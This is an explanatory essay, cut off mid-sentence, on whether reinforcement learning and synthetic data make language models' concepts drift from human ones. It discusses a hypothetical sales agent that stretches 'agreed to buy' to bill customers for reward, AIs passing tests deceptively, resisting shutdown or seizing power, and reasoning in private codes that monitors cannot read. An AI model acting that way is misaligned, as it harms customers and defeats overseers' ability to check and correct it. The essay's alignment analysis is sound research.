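# Will reinforcement learning and self-generated data pull AI concepts away from human ones?

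## Background: concepts, training stages and what would count as drift

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In the first and usually longest part of its training the text comes mostly from people, and many researchers in AI safety take some comfort from that. A network that got good at predicting human writing probably represents the world in concepts close to human ones, so people can state values to it in ordinary words and expect the words to mean roughly what they intended. That tie between a model's concepts and ours is the human-text anchor. A growing share of training now comes from elsewhere: rewards for correct answers, games and problems that a system sets itself, text that other models wrote. Concept drift here means movement of a model's concepts away from human ones during training. (Machine-learning engineers have long used the phrase for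 something else, a change over time in the data a system receives.)

### Ontologies, and the values that depend on them

A system's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world and make decisions. Its values depend on its ontology because a goal has to be about something the system represents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent that knows classical physics has the goal of holding a region of space at a set temperature, defined as a certain amount of movement among atoms. Someone then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new physics, and the agent's new model may not mention them at all. The goal's wording is unchanged, but it is no longer obvious which states of the world satisfy it, a problem called an ontological crisis.

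Some crises are easy to resolve. De Blanc tried searching for a map from the states of the new ontology to those of the old one, then giving each new state the value of the old state it maps to. In the test case, an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a four-square corridor learned that the corridor had five squares. The search found a map under which only the right-hand square of the longer corridor had any value, which matches common sense. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

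A system can change its ontology without discovering new physics, by finding a more efficient way to represent facts it already has. *Ontology identification*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is likely to happen long before any discovery about what the world is made of. New physics is therefore probably the wrong thing to watch for, though it provides clean examples. The warning applies directly to neural networks, because training one is in large part a search for representations that do the job better.

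### Ontology identification, in the typical case and the worst case

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the worry into a concrete problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake, and a predictor that forecasts those images correctly must in some form represent the theft. The goal is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. One possible reporter, the translator, finds what corresponds to "diamond" and "room" in the predictor's model and uses that to answer. Another works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people can tell what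 happened, and only those cases are available for training, so nothing in the data favours the translator. The underlying problem is ontology identification, which means finding how the terms in which a model predicts well correspond to human concepts.

Christiano and colleagues chose a method that does not depend on how often that correspondence would be hard to find. One researcher proposes a training strategy, another looks for any plausible situation in which it fails, and one such situation is enough to reject it. They consider, for example, a predictor whose best model of the world has discarded every familiar human concept. This is worst-case reasoning, which covers anything that could go wrong in a system nobody has ruled out. They use it because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI will fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Their forecast is milder. They think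 a deep mismatch over physics is unlikely, and they allow that language models may think mostly in human concepts. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which a person would not recognise what the model uses as a set of abstractions at all.

Typical-case reasoning is about what systems trained like ours will probably be like. For example, the essay *Success without dignity* presents it as plausible that a great deal of pretraining on text gives a model well-developed humanlike concepts, including the idea of doing what the supervisor is hoping for, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning could then aim the model at that idea. This argument depends heavily on the amount of reinforcement learning being relatively small.

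People often mix worst-case reasoning with reasoning about how likely a failure is. The post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* offers a useful way to separate them. A misaligned AI would search for holes in its overseers' defences, so even one hole matters. The training process is not an adversary of this kind, so if it could produce bad models, the risk depends on how common they are among all the models it could produce. Concept drift is a question about what training produces, so experiments that measure how often it happens, and how far it goes, are the right sort of evidence. However, reinforcement learning optimises strongly for reward, and where the reward departs from what people meant, it can find the gap even though nothing in the process is hostile.

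### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the training stages well because its developers published the data and intermediate versions for each one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly from web pages, academic papers and similar material. The network's only task was to predict the next token. Pretraining produces the base model. The human-written material is slightly diluted even at this stage, because before finishing the base model the team trained it on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included some worked reasoning of the kind that later stages use.

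Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the examples included model-written ones with a long chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer).

The next stage in the classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model, usually under a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Human judgement still guides the training, but indirectly, through the reward model. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that takes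 less compute, in which the model trains to favour the better response in each of many pairs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers often skip the preference stage for work on reasoning and agents.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the human judge with a program. The program checks the final result, such as a numerical answer or a set of software tests, and rewards the model if it passes, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for preferring RLVR when training the Mellum2 model. Every prompt used had an unambiguous automatic check, so there was no need to rely on a reward model and its errors.

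Synthetic data, meaning data made by models, is used in every stage of training rather than in a separate one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it removed the output of weaker models from its pretraining text because it judged that such text mostly repeats what is already there. But in post-training, it trained the model to construct its own practice tasks, rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and free of errors. The pipeline ends with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives them. For the earlier *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then used distillation in place of a final mixed round of reinforcement learning. Models trained in these ways get much of their late training from other models.

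The new sources vary enormously in size. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted about 1.12 million processor-hours for the larger Olmo 3 model up to the point where its versions branch, and about 97,000, roughly a twelfth as much, for the post-training specific to the reasoning version. The gap is wider when measured by the amount of text the network learned from, which was about 19 billion tokens in RLVR and some 5.5 trillion in pretraining. Most of the energy in that post-training went into generating attempts, and only a little into adjusting the network in response. Some commercial models use far more post-training relative to pretraining. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training that coding model used more computing power than pretraining its base model. Computing power is a poor measure of how far concepts move, but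 "a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning" no longer describes every current model.

### KL divergence

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. It measures how much the model's new probability distribution differs from its old one, and is zero when the two are equal. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one.

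Suppose a base model continues a certain sentence with "so" half the time and "therefore" half the time, and after training the split is 90 to 10. With natural logarithms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

The order of the distributions matters, and averaging over the old distribution instead gives 0.511. More importantly for drift, the formula contains only probabilities, so the answer would still be 0.368 if the two outcomes were "fair" and "unfair" as verdicts on the same business deal. A large KL divergence may therefore reflect a change of style, while a small average over many prompts can hide a reversal on a few important ones.

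The measure also helps to show what each stage pulls a model towards. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining and SFT both minimise the KL divergence from the training data to the model, so in pretraining the target is largely what people wrote. When reinforcement learning uses a right-or-wrong reward, its target is the model's own distribution of answers with the wrong ones removed. An ideal update does not change the proportions among the correct answers. Real updates are noisy, and the noise accumulates until the target drifts and narrows. In both cases, human text is no longer part of the target and influences it only through what the model has already learned from that text.

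### Four kinds of drift

"The model's concepts changed" can mean four different things. In an invented case that helps separate them, a company trains a sales agent under the rule that it must not bill anyone who has not agreed to buy, then continues training it with rewards for revenue. In the table, a feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that represents something, such as a topic or property, and a probe is a small program meant to detect a concept in that activity. Each observation must be compared with the base model.

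| Kind | What happens | In the sales agent | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same concept gets new words | It writes "cust ok" in place of "the customer agreed" | The text changes, but the same features respond to the same cases and the same decisions follow |
| Addition | New concepts appear beside the human ones | It sorts customers by a pattern in their replies that English has no word for, and still checks for agreement | Features appear that the base model lacked, and the old ones still affect decisions |
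| Disuse | The model still represents the human concept, which no longer drives decisions | It registers whether the customer agreed, and bills whenever a complaint looks unlikely | A probe still finds the concept, but altering it inside the network no longer alters the decision |
| Loss | The model no longer represents the human concept | Agreeing and failing to object look the same to it | Probes that worked on the base model, and new ones trained afresh, find nothing, and the model cannot tell the cases apart when asked |

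Loss is the hardest of these to establish, since a bad probe may miss a concept that is still there. Whether a model represents a concept is also a matter of degree. The vault's predictor might record what occupies each point in space instead of having a variable for the diamond's location. A short calculation would recover the location, so it would be odd to call the concept lost. But that calculation could grow longer as the model's own terms move away from ours, with no obvious point at which the concept counts as lost. Christiano and colleagues discuss this difficulty at length. Disuse has a cleaner test, but it requires intervening in the network, not just reading from it.

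Only disuse and loss directly threaten a value that a model learned in human concepts. After rewording, the billing rule works as before, although a person who monitors the agent by reading its notes may no longer understand them. Addition also leaves the rule in place, but may raise cases that the rule never settled. *Ontology identification* gives the example of a machine that is built to make diamonds and counts carbon atoms. When it learns about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14 is carbon. After disuse, the rule still refers to something but no longer affects what the agent does, whereas after loss it has nothing left to refer to. Disuse looks easier to repair, because the concept is still there for further training to reconnect.

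Much disuse would be harmless. Chemists gave up phlogiston, for example, without any effect on people's values. The danger depends on which concepts are lost. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts for everyday things such as dogs and chairs should stay close to ours even in very advanced systems, because there may be no better way to pick out a dog than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics, it argues, will probably be replaced, as human ones have been repeatedly. Consent, harm and honesty are everyday concepts too, but no one can point at them the way they can point at a dog, and a reward for revenue or for passing tests gives a model little reason to keep them precise. The question for each new source of training is therefore which of the four kinds of drift it produces, and how strongly.

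## How pretraining on human text ties a model's concepts to ours

The argument that pretraining ties a model's concepts to ours has three steps. First, a network must represent what writers mean in order to predict their writing well. Second, it learns to do this in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Third, later training therefore starts with human concepts already in the model, and building a motive from an existing concept is easier than forming a new one. If all three hold, developers who reward honest answers have a fair chance of getting a model that aims at honesty rather than at a similar concept that humans have no word for.

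*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what prediction requires with a story partly written by a base model. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing the story sensibly requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that AIs trained with current methods will have strange drives that happen to earn reward in training but later lead to disaster. A common comparison is natural selection, which shaped people to spread their genes, yet people invented condoms. Carlsmith answers that natural selection could not have made people want genetic fitness for its own sake,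 because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model has to learn what honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness mean very early, so training can aim at them directly. Carlsmith calls motivation human-like if it uses human concepts, whatever its goals, so an AI whose only goal was paperclips would qualify if it had the human concept of a paperclip.

Carlsmith has doubts about the argument too. A model can know exactly what honesty is without being inclined to be honest. Researchers who look inside networks have found many features that people recognise, but they are also most likely to find and report features of that kind. Some reasoning transcripts from recent models seem to come from a strange mind. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that today's models, if fully understood, would turn out to have alien motives, and that more powerful models built in the same way will have them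 as well. But anyone who treats a chatbot's bizarre outburst as evidence of alien motives should also treat the many ordinary conversations as evidence against them.

### Human-like concepts in base models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether text prediction alone produces human-like concepts. They used only base models, so none of their results depend on later training. They mainly tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it one or more descriptions paired with words, then a new description, and checked whether it produced the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". It gave the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example pair and 89.5% with 24.

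A lookup table could do some of this, so the researchers added a misleading example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a meaningless label. When that was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct pairs for other concepts, it moved towards the right word, which suggests that it was using the relationships between concepts.

They then took the network's internal state when it was about to name each concept, and used the distances between these states to predict human judgements. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed position, was one of the baselines.

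| Test | Llama 3 70B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two words are (correlation with people) | 0.776 | FastText: 0.464 |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | FastText: 43.5%; guessing: 33.3%; ceiling set by how far people agree: 67.7% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 90.6% | FastText: 77.9% |
| Placing objects on scales, such as animals by speed | Median correlation 0.817; above 0.5 on 48 of 52 scales | Agreement between two halves of the human raters: 0.954 |

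The states also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the same objects. The model did worst where people had judged by colour or texture, as one would expect of a model trained only on text.

These results support the idea that pretraining ties a model's concepts to ours, but they are mostly about objects. Xu and colleagues say they have yet to examine abstract concepts properly, and honesty and consent are abstract. They also point out that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. So even before reinforcement learning, a base model may represent a human concept without using it much.

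*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker match. The study used data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A dress, for example, is a more typical piece of clothing than a sticking plaster. The researchers used a standard algorithm to group the items by their positions inside each of more than 40 models, then scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' stored word entries and 0.55 at the best layer. Within categories the match was poor, with a correlation with human typicality ratings below 0.2 for most models.

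The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The low typicality scores come from the entry a network stores for a word before it has any context, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied a definition and up to dozens of worked examples. A model may have a graded, human-like concept of clothing that appears only when the prompt elicits it.

Shani and colleagues also offer a reason why models might group things differently from people. They score any sorting of items $X$ into categories $C$ by

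$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{e_i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, and it is small when there are few categories. The second is the average squared distance between an item's position $e_i$ and the centre of its category $\bar e_c$, so it is small when categories are tight. The weight $\beta$ sets how much tightness matters. A lower total means more efficient categories, and the models' totals are lower than the human ones. People keep distinctions that the formula penalizes. If this is right, training on human text already pushes models somewhat away from human concepts, because a network with limited capacity benefits from compressing them.

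Two studies give some support to the claim that concepts form early, though neither followed a moral concept. Shani and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 versions saved during training. The model formed categories quickly, then moved the processing of meaning from its deep layers to its middle ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared versions of the small model Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. It used a crosscoder, a tool that finds one shared list of features for several models and shows which model uses each. Features that responded to particular tokens gave way to ones that responded to abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after test accuracy had levelled off. Abstract features therefore form later than everyday categories, but still well before post-training.

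Marks and colleagues review the evidence that post-training reuses what a model learned in pretraining. A feature-finding tool fitted to a base model usually also works on the post-trained version. In one experiment, narrow training on bad examples made GPT-4o misbehave broadly, and the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The training appears to have strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from human writing. The main weakness of this evidence is that features learned from scratch in post-training may be harder to interpret. If so, the features that researchers can study are disproportionately the reused ones.

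### What people call a tree, and what is a tree

If a base model has the human concept of a tree, Gao (2023) asks in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* which concept that is: the process people use to call things trees, or the real trees they mean to pick out. A good enough fake can fool that process, and people would change some of their judgments after studying botany. A model that predicts what people write benefits from learning the fallible process, because that process produces the text. It gains much less from knowing which objects are really trees in cases where people cannot tell. "Really a tree" may not be well defined either, since people might keep revising their judgments indefinitely.

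This is the diamond-in-the-vault problem again, and asking for the truth in plain English does not solve it. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene. The person understands that they are being asked what is actually happening, but still has to work out the answer from the molecules.

For values, the distinction means that pretraining anchors a model to what people recognise as honest, which includes a misleading answer that no reader would catch. One commenter suggested that the fallible concept might be good enough for honesty and for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), as long as nothing optimises very hard against it. Gao found that plausible, but said the argument was about far more capable systems. Another commenter thought that live feedback from a person would force the model to learn what trees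 really are. Gao disagreed, because a papier-mâché tree would still fool the person giving the feedback.

Gao also expects human text itself to make a model's concepts somewhat strange. People are very bad at predicting text, some of the text is computer logs, and a network may receive "tree" and "Tree", each with and without a space in front, as four unrelated symbols. Gao expects a model's best account of the world to move further from ours as the model becomes more capable. Gao remains somewhat optimistic, in large part because some concepts may be universal enough that even a very different mind would have them, or something close to them.

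### Natural abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a general form of that hope. It holds that many different minds settle on the same concepts, because the world makes some ways of summarising it much more useful than others. If it is true, a model's concepts could stay close to ours even after the model stops learning mainly from human text.

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values. The argument rests on their limited capacity. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but no part of it would represent them. A programmer who wanted to aim an AI at those values would have to specify where among the molecules they were. Real networks have far too little capacity for such a simulation.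 They can carry only a little information from one place to another, so they keep the information that matters at a distance. For example, the presence of a tree has detectable effects far away, while random noise in the air drowns out the effects of any one molecule's exact position in it. Researchers had found simple representations of "tree" in many kinds of network.

Later training might then settle on that representation, but only under narrow conditions. Any data about what people want is a proxy that reflects how someone collected it. The data has to be good enough to lead the model to its concept of human values, but too noisy for the model to discover that it would score better by predicting the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no data that meets both conditions. Wentworth puts the chance of success at only 10–20% even if the model has the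 simple representation, and the chance of the whole path working at about 10%. Long training against an exact reward should make success less likely, since it gives the model more opportunities to learn what determines its score.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of the disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI risk to whether natural abstraction holds. If it fails badly, people cannot translate instructions, values or probably even corrigibility into terms the AI uses, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. Such translation is possible if natural abstraction holds. Wentworth sees a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right in expecting it to fail.

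In the discussion below that post, Wentworth describes an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could talk to people without using human concepts, by simulating which sounds from its loudspeaker would achieve its goals. A commenter objected that such a capable system could easily adopt human concepts when it needed them, as physicists still use Newton's mechanics. Wentworth replied that it would have no reason to, because its simulator predicts better than those concepts do.

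Another commenter said this would matter when no person is there to approve or object. If someone is present, the AI can predict their actual reaction. Otherwise, "would a human accept this?" has to refer to something inside the AI's own model that training never checked in such cases. The objector answered that somebody could always be present, and that a system trained on text would have had extensive practice at reading people's opinions out of its simulation of them. The quantum model is a worst case that would take too much computation to run, but the point about absent overseers applies to any AI that works unsupervised.

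Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the view Wentworth had described. Yudkowsky expects some match between AI and human concepts in the purely predictive parts of science, such as the concept of an electron. He expects more mismatch for concepts about possible actions, and the most for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" is a reflective concept, and an AI that feels nothing like effort may sort problems quite differently. Yudkowsky says human values and corrigibility are both heavily reflective.

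That order is bad for alignment because the concepts that matter most rank worst. Text prediction reduces the problem somewhat, since people write constantly about what they find difficult, painful or fair, and a model has to represent these things to predict what they write. However, it learns them as facts about people, and prediction does not make it apply them to its own choices. Yudkowsky suspects that the larger disagreement is about that last point, whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at anything its builders intend, even when its concepts translate well into ours. Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to do this either.

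Experiments have begun to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, an idea related to natural abstraction. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, the hypothesis proposes that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data such as text and images, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that base models that did well at naming concepts arranged them in similar ways, while weak models differed from one another. But all of those models had learned from human text, so the similarity could come from the text rather than the world.

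Two newer studies suggest that much of the similarity between models does not come from the world. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that don't look alike. This is better explained by models learning which words occur together than by all of them reaching the same deeper meanings. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of networks arrange the same inputs. Untrained copies of language models scored 0.864 and the trained models scored 0.612, so a good part of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure would not prove that two models represent the same things. None of this refutes natural abstraction,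 but agreement among models trained on human text is poor evidence for what models would learn without it.

### Olah's curve

Even if the training data stayed the same, greater ability alone might move a model's concepts away from ours. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's curve of how easily people can understand models as they grow stronger. In Olah's account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts then become clearer up to about human level, beyond which they stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Olah's evidence that concepts become clearer came from image recognition, where InceptionV1 was both better than the older AlexNet and easier to interpret. Hubinger thought the final drop in understanding might reflect the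 limits of a human observer, and that an observer with AI assistance might still understand the models.

The later dispute was about the dip, which became known as the valley of confused abstractions. In *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that language models have one. Tiny image models are hard to interpret, but single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. Olah replied that the graph was a vague intuition he drew for a talk in about 2017, and that people should not take it too seriously. Image models did seem to show some such trend. Among networks that read handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and larger ones gradually become easier.

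Small networks might be hard to interpret for reasons other than muddled concepts. They might memorise their training examples, or store more features than they have neurons, so that the features overlap. Olah thought overlap was the main difficulty in interpreting language models. So a network may have human concepts and still be hard to interpret because they overlap.

The predicted fall into alien concepts at the end of the curve matters most for drift, but the participants in that exchange said little about it and offered no measurements. It remains a guess about models stronger than any Olah had examined.

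### When less of the competence comes from human text

Human writing may not remain the main source of a model's abilities. Developers might find that training on formal proofs on many topics, or in a very large artificial environment that demands general reasoning, teaches a network to think well, and that the skill carries over to the physical world. The model might then reason with other concepts and use the human ones, which it would still represent, mainly to write good English and predict public opinion. This would be most likely in a system that learned mostly from reward in a synthetic environment. Mixing in human data throughout training might be enough to prevent it.

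Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go from a random start, with no human games, so whatever drives their play cannot come from human characters. They expect that massively scaling up post-training would make language models less like their base models. But post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they did not notice that thinking of AI assistants as human-like characters became any less useful for predicting behaviour, though this is an impression from daily work with the models rather than a measurement. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* was most concerned about the stage at which reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. Cursor's Composer 1.5 has already used more computing power for post-training as a whole than for pretraining.

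### How much alienness safety can tolerate

Carlsmith's reply to the book does not depend on pretraining keeping models' concepts close to ours. It applies even if models end up with somewhat alien motives. Carlsmith accepts that if a very powerful AI optimised the whole future for a slightly wrong goal, the result could be worthless to us, and concludes that nobody should build an AI to do that. Carlsmith thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain options, such as resisting shutdown or taking power.

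An AI that uses concepts such as honesty to reject actions doesn't need them to match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two will differ in some unusual cases, but those need not be the cases that matter, and the difference need not be catastrophic. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, so their concept of a cat is not ours, yet they recognise most new photographs of cats. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much closer match, because the search would exploit every difference between the two concepts. Rejecting dishonest actions is more like recognising a cat. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals ruin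 the future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong standards for rejecting actions lead an AI to seize power.

The reply is weaker when the concept is under pressure. An AI that must make as much money as possible without lying has a reason to look for plans that fall just outside its concept of lying, and with enough options it will probably find one. Reinforcement learning can apply the same pressure during training. If the sales agent with the billing rule earns more reward whenever it stretches "agreed to buy", training will tend to stretch the concept, and the results of its developers' earlier tests will no longer apply to the agent.

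The comparison with image classifiers also leaves out deception. An AI with alien long-term goals might behave well on a test to get past its examiners, which a classifier never does, and Carlsmith is very worried about this. A large jump in ability is another problem, because it can give an AI choices quite unlike any in its training. Carlsmith hopes that developers will raise an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it any. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to meet radically new situations constantly, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options.

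Even if an AI starts with the right motive, an ontological crisis could undermine it, because the AI's concept of lying may stop covering the same acts once the AI describes the world in other terms. Carlsmith lists this as an open problem. He accepts alien concepts mainly in AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. He thinks relying on alien motives to keep a superintelligence from taking power would be extremely dangerous, and that the intermediate AIs should help people find another way to build one before anyone has to take that risk.

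## What outcome rewards constrain and what they leave free

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RLVR) scores only the final answer, so it neither directly rewards nor directly penalizes the human concepts that a model learned in pretraining. Whether the model keeps them depends on how training searches for better answers and on how many of those answers it can reach through human-style reasoning.

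### The objective

Let $x$ be a problem, $z$ the chain of thought and $y^*$ the correct answer, and let $\pi$ stand for the model's probabilities. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward as the chance of a correct answer. With the sum over reasoning texts written out, it is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\Big[\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\Big].$$

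The sum covers every string of tokens the model could write before it answers, including clear English, abbreviations and apparent gibberish. Each string is valued only by the second factor, the chance that the right answer follows it. If a clear proof and a page of private shorthand both lead to the right answer 95% of the time, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change $J$. No term measures whether $z$ resembles anything a person has written or whether its words keep their usual meanings.

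Outcome rewards leave the model free to change its reasoning, but they favor an unusual way of reasoning only if it gets more answers right.

### One update

Most of the experiments on this question use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model writes several responses to one problem, often eight or sixteen, and a program marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each response did than the rest of its group:

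$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight responses pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the passing responses and lowers it for every token in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. The step that solved the problem gets the same credit as a stray phrase in the same response. Only averaging over many samples separates the two, so some odd wording can spread by accident.

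A clipping rule keeps each step small. For each token, let $\rho_t$ be its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a passing response by more than 20% doesn't increase the training objective any further. This limit resets with each new batch of responses, so clipping slows the model's movement but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

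The model learns only from text that it has just written, which researchers call on-policy training, so a private code that it never writes can't earn a reward. If all eight responses to a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Early training therefore stays close to what the model already does.

### The KL penalty

Many versions of RLVR also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

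$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $y$ is a whole output, reasoning included, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between outputs must gain nothing, which requires

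$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

So each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then everything is rescaled.

Take a base model that reasons in English 99% of the time and in a private code 1% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each language as a single choice with a fixed average reward. If the rewards are equal, the factors cancel and the split stays at 99 to 1. If the code earns 0.95 and English 0.90, then

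$$\frac{\text{code}}{\text{English}}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.05/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the exponential is about 1.65, and the code's share rises only to 1.6%. At $\beta=0.01$ it is about 148, and the share reaches 60%. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested $\beta=0.001$ in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), and at that strength English would all but disappear. Whether a five-point advantage replaces the language the model reasons in or barely changes it therefore depends on $\beta$, which engineers choose for other reasons.

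The simplification matters, though, because it assumes that the model can choose a language but cannot get better at reasoning in either. Applying the formula to individual texts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives every correct text the same factor, whatever its language. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of wrong texts approaches zero, and the code's share approaches $0.01\times0.95/(0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.90)$, or about 1.1%. The code takes over only where switching to it is an easier way to stop making mistakes than reasoning better in English. That is most likely on problems where the model's English reasoning keeps failing.

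Reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's probabilities, does not remove the danger. For this reversed penalty, a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) limits English to at most 20% in the single-choice example with $\beta=0.01$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards one winner to the goal of maximising expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pull.

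Developers often drop the penalty. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) notes that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, removes it to encourage exploration. Others keep the penalty but change the reference model. According to *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for unusually long training, periodically resets the reference model. With resets, the penalty limits how fast the model drifts but not how far. If training reached the optimum between resets, ten resets at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the code's odds by $e^{0.5\times10}$, the same factor as one run at $\beta=0.01$.

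### Three theorems on language drift

Language drift is movement of a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller define it as

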